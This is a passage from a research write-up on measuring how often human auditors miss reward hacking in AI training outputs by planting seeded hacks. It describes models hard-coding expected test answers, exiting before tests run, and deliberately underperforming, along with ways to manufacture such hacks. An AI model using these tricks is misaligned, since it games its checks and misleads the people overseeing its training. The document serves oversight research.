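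In that test, the odds of missing a real bug were about 3.2 times the odds of missing an inserted one. If the same ratio applied to the auditor who found 65% of her seeds, her hit rate on real hacks would be about 36%, and nine finds would imply about 25 hacks. The ratio comes from AI reviewers and hardware bugs, so this only illustrates how far off the simple estimate could be.

Results from mutation testing, in which programmers make small changes to a program to see whether its tests detect them, are more mixed. *Efficiently Finding Higher-Order Mutants* (2020) cites a study in which 73% of real faults were coupled to such changes, meaning roughly that tests that detect the changes also detect the fault. It also cites evidence that more than half of real faults involve more than two places in the code. Many hacks are similarly spread over several steps.

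### Sorting seeds by difficulty

The 1977 report suggests sorting defects by difficulty and estimating each group separately. The table applies this to two invented audits. In both, the auditor finds 26 of 40 planted hacks and nine real ones, so the simple formula gives an estimate of 14 real hacks in total.

| Kind of hack | Seeds found | Audit A: real hacks found | Audit A: estimate | Audit B: real hacks found | Audit B: estimate |
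|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 24 of 30 | 8 | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| Subtle | 2 of 10 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| All | 26 of 40 | 9 | 15 | 9 | 26 |

Audit B has nearly twice as many hacks as the simple formula suggests, because many of its hacks are of the kind the auditor usually misses. The figure for subtle hacks is very uncertain, because finding 2 of 10 seeds is compatible with a hit rate from 6% to 51%. The auditor found four subtle hacks in audit B, so the total could be as low as 8 or as high as 70. Teams should therefore plant more subtle seeds than blatant ones, even if subtle hacks are less common. If the auditor finds no hacks in a category, seeded or real, the method gives no usable estimate for it.

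### Where seeds come from

Past audits are the easiest source of seeds, but they record only hacks that somebody noticed, so these seeds are likely to be too easy to spot. It is better to use hacks that auditors passed as clean and that were discovered later, for example when a developer repaired the tests and the model's score dropped. Similarly, the mammograms that Evans and colleagues slipped into a hospital's queue included cancers that an earlier reader had missed.

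Labelled datasets offer more variety. Quan and colleagues pooled material from eleven public datasets into 92,761 rows, each with its source recorded. METR's collection contains 103 unprompted runs with reward hacking. Engineers reviewing the synthetic transcripts by Deshpande and colleagues rejected about a fifth of them. Their average ratings were 2.96 out of 3 for realism and 2.5 out of 5 for how hard the hack was to detect. The ratings show that the transcripts are believable, but not that their hacks are as hard to find as those from a particular training run.

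A team can also ask a model to hack, although METR found that this "did not work very well". Prompting for deliberate underperformance worked better, but the examples were often obvious, and the models would mention in their reasoning that they had been told to misbehave. METR had another model remove these remarks. It edited all its reasoning traces the same way, including those from ordinary runs, so that signs of editing wouldn't give the prompted runs away. Audit teams could likewise run some clean outputs through the process they use to make planted hacks.

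Another way to get hacks is to make honest success impossible. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used 103 coding problems with tests altered to be wrong, and gave the model hints about two tricks, hard-coding the expected answers and exiting before the tests run. Any solution that passes wrong tests is suspect, so the hacks are easy to identify. But a solution that hard-codes wrong answers contradicts the task description, which gives the auditor a clue she wouldn't have in a normal run.

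The most promising method for long transcripts is to insert a hack into a real, honest one. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) built part of their benchmark, HackBench, this way because they had collected few natural hacks, of only a few types. A model added commands that carried out a chosen hack, then changed only the later terminal output that those commands would have affected. Two other models checked that the result was a hack and that the transcript was consistent, and people settled disagreements between the two. HackBench contains 128 of these transcripts and 41 with natural hacks. The median transcript has 264 commands, only one of which belongs to the hack, and more than a million characters.

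### Matching seeds to real outputs

A planted hack should come from the same model and training environment as the outputs around it, or at least look as though it did. It should have a similar length and format and pass the verifier, because auditors usually read accepted outputs. Bundt and colleagues warn that injected code can have odd variable names or steps that don't fit the rest of the program.

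A simple way to test whether auditors can recognize seeds is to give someone who isn't auditing the run 20 seeds and 20 real hacks and ask which are planted. If she does much better than guessing, the auditors may be able to as well. But a seed can pass this test and still be too easy to find.

Someone should also confirm that every seed is really a hack. Mahmud found six modules in his benchmark that failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. Before he removed them, they accounted for half of all the bugs that reviewers seemed to miss. Similarly, a faulty seed would count as a miss against an auditor who correctly passed it.

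### Auditors who know about the seeds

The seeding estimate for a batch applies to real hacks only if auditors treat seeds and real hacks alike. If knowing about the seeds makes auditors more careful with every output, the estimate of 14 hacks still holds for the 2,000 outputs they read that way, but the same auditors might catch fewer than 65% of hacks in audits without seeds.

Auditors may behave differently when they know an audit is seeded, because people in Miyazaki's experiment searched better on camera. *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* (Cameron, 2013) describes seeding without informing the testers. However, secret tests of employees could damage trust, and they work only until somebody finds out. It would be fairer to seed every audit and tell auditors that some outputs are seeds, without saying how many or which. This would also solve the measurement problem, because auditors'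 ordinary behaviour would then be their behaviour in a seeded audit.

### How many seeds to plant

The precision of the hit rate depends on the number of seeds, which affect auditors mainly by making hacks more common. A team can therefore measure misses with a fairly low seed rate. In the worked example, seeds make up 2% of what the auditor reads, and the real hacks bring prevalence to about 2.6%. The experiments in which planting improved detection used much higher rates.

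Planting hacks in even 2% of outputs may affect the hit rate, because it makes hacks nearly four times as common as the real 0.7%. The ideal auditor from the theory section, with a d′ of 2 and a 20-to-1 cost ratio, would raise her hit rate from 51% to 76%, but real people adjust less. The auditor's hit rate would rise only to about 54% if she moved her criterion by the same fraction of the ideal shift as the radiologists whom Evans and colleagues tested, and to about 70% if she moved it by the same fraction as Fleck and Mitroff's observers. Spreading the same 40 seeds over 8,000 outputs would cut the seed rate to 0.5% without making the estimate of the hit rate less precise, so a team that audits continuously should pool its seed results over several weeks.

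A team that wants to improve detection needs to plant hacks at a higher rate and give auditors prompt feedback, as in the labelling contests run by Epping and colleagues, and has to accept more false alarms. If the team also uses the same audit to measure detection, the hit rate is hard to interpret because the auditors are being trained during the measurement.

### Running a seeded audit

Software should place the planted hacks at random positions, so that an auditor can't learn to expect one every 50 outputs. One coordinator should hold the list of planted hacks and see all reports first. Otherwise an engineer might try to fix a hack that never happened in the run.

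The coordinator should count a seed as found only if the auditor points to the hack. In Mahmud's study, the model Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy modules as buggy but gave a correct explanation for only 41%. An auditor who reports many outputs on vague suspicion would catch some seeds by luck.

If the seeds are meant to measure what auditors miss, feedback should wait until the end of the audit round. The coordinator can then go through the missed seeds with the auditor, which trains the auditor to recognize such hacks in later rounds. The team should then retire those seeds, because auditors may remember them or describe them to colleagues. Each round therefore needs new seeds of similar difficulty, which adds to the work of seeding.

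To keep seeds out of training, the team should add them to a copy of the outputs that exists only for the audit, after the training system has taken what it needs. Each seed needs an identifier that the auditor's screen doesn't show, so that the team can remove the seeds before it calculates the hack rate, corrects any rewards or trains a hack detector on the auditors' verdicts. Removing them before training the detector is easy to forget, and a detector trained on a seed that an auditor missed would learn that the hack is acceptable. Keeping seeds private is also sensible. METR released only part of its collection, partly to keep some transcripts that models and monitors would not have seen.

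**Following the hit rate through a session.** Cameron divides the number of seeds found by a given time by the total number planted. For an audit, it is more useful to plot the share of each half hour's seeds that the auditor found, because a cumulative figure makes a late decline harder to see. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 50%, the team needs about 90 seeds in the early period and 90 in the late one, so it has to combine many sessions. It should also plot false alarms and reading time, and keep blatant and subtle seeds separate, since missed blatant ones suggest lapses in attention.

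### An experiment on rarity in hack audits

A seeded audit measures the hit rate at one prevalence. Testing whether rarity itself makes auditors miss more hacks requires an experiment that varies prevalence and keeps the hacks the same. A feasible version would split 90 software engineers who are used to reading model output into three groups of 30. Each engineer would read 200 short outputs over two sessions, spending about two minutes on each output.

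| Group | Test hacks | Other hacks | Clean outputs | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 4 | 0 | 196 | 2% |
| Intermediate | 4 | 16 | 180 | 10% |
| Common | 4 | 96 | 100 | 50% |

The main comparison would use only the test hacks. They would come from a pool of 40, and each would appear three times in every group, at matching points in the session, so easier hacks or different timing could not explain a difference between groups. Each group would also read the same 100 clean outputs, so that false alarms could be compared. Auditors would be told the true share of hacks at the start, because announcements seem able to set expectations without feedback, and they would not learn the right answers until the end. The researchers need to be certain which outputs are clean, so they should use tasks where a program can detect hacks.

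The main outcome would be the miss rate on test hacks. Auditors would also rate how suspicious each output looks and mark the passage that worries them, which would help distinguish a stricter criterion from a lower d′. If the software recorded which parts of an output each auditor opened and for how long, the researchers could tell whether an auditor who missed a hack had read it or never reached it.

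Each group would produce 120 readings of test hacks. About 90 would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in misses from 30% to 50%, and the other 30 allow for differences between auditors. The early laboratory experiments found an effect of roughly that size, but the true effect could well be smaller. Detecting a rise from 30% to 40% would take about 115 auditors in each group, and the 90-person version already needs about 600 hours of reading. Testing a prevalence of 0.1% with the same number of hack readings would take 4,000 hours for that group alone, so the experiment can't directly cover the rarest hacks. Its outputs also take only two minutes to read, so the results wouldn't reveal much about million-character transcripts.

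If the 2% group missed more test hacks and raised fewer false alarms on the shared clean outputs, that would match the low-prevalence effect. More false alarms in that group would point to prevalence-induced concept change instead. The same experiment could also check whether artificial test hacks are easier to catch than real ones. If half of the test hacks came from real training runs and half were written for the experiment, the three groups together would give 180 readings of each kind, enough to detect a difference in hit rate of about 15 percentage points. Audit teams could then correct their estimates for test hacks that are too easy.
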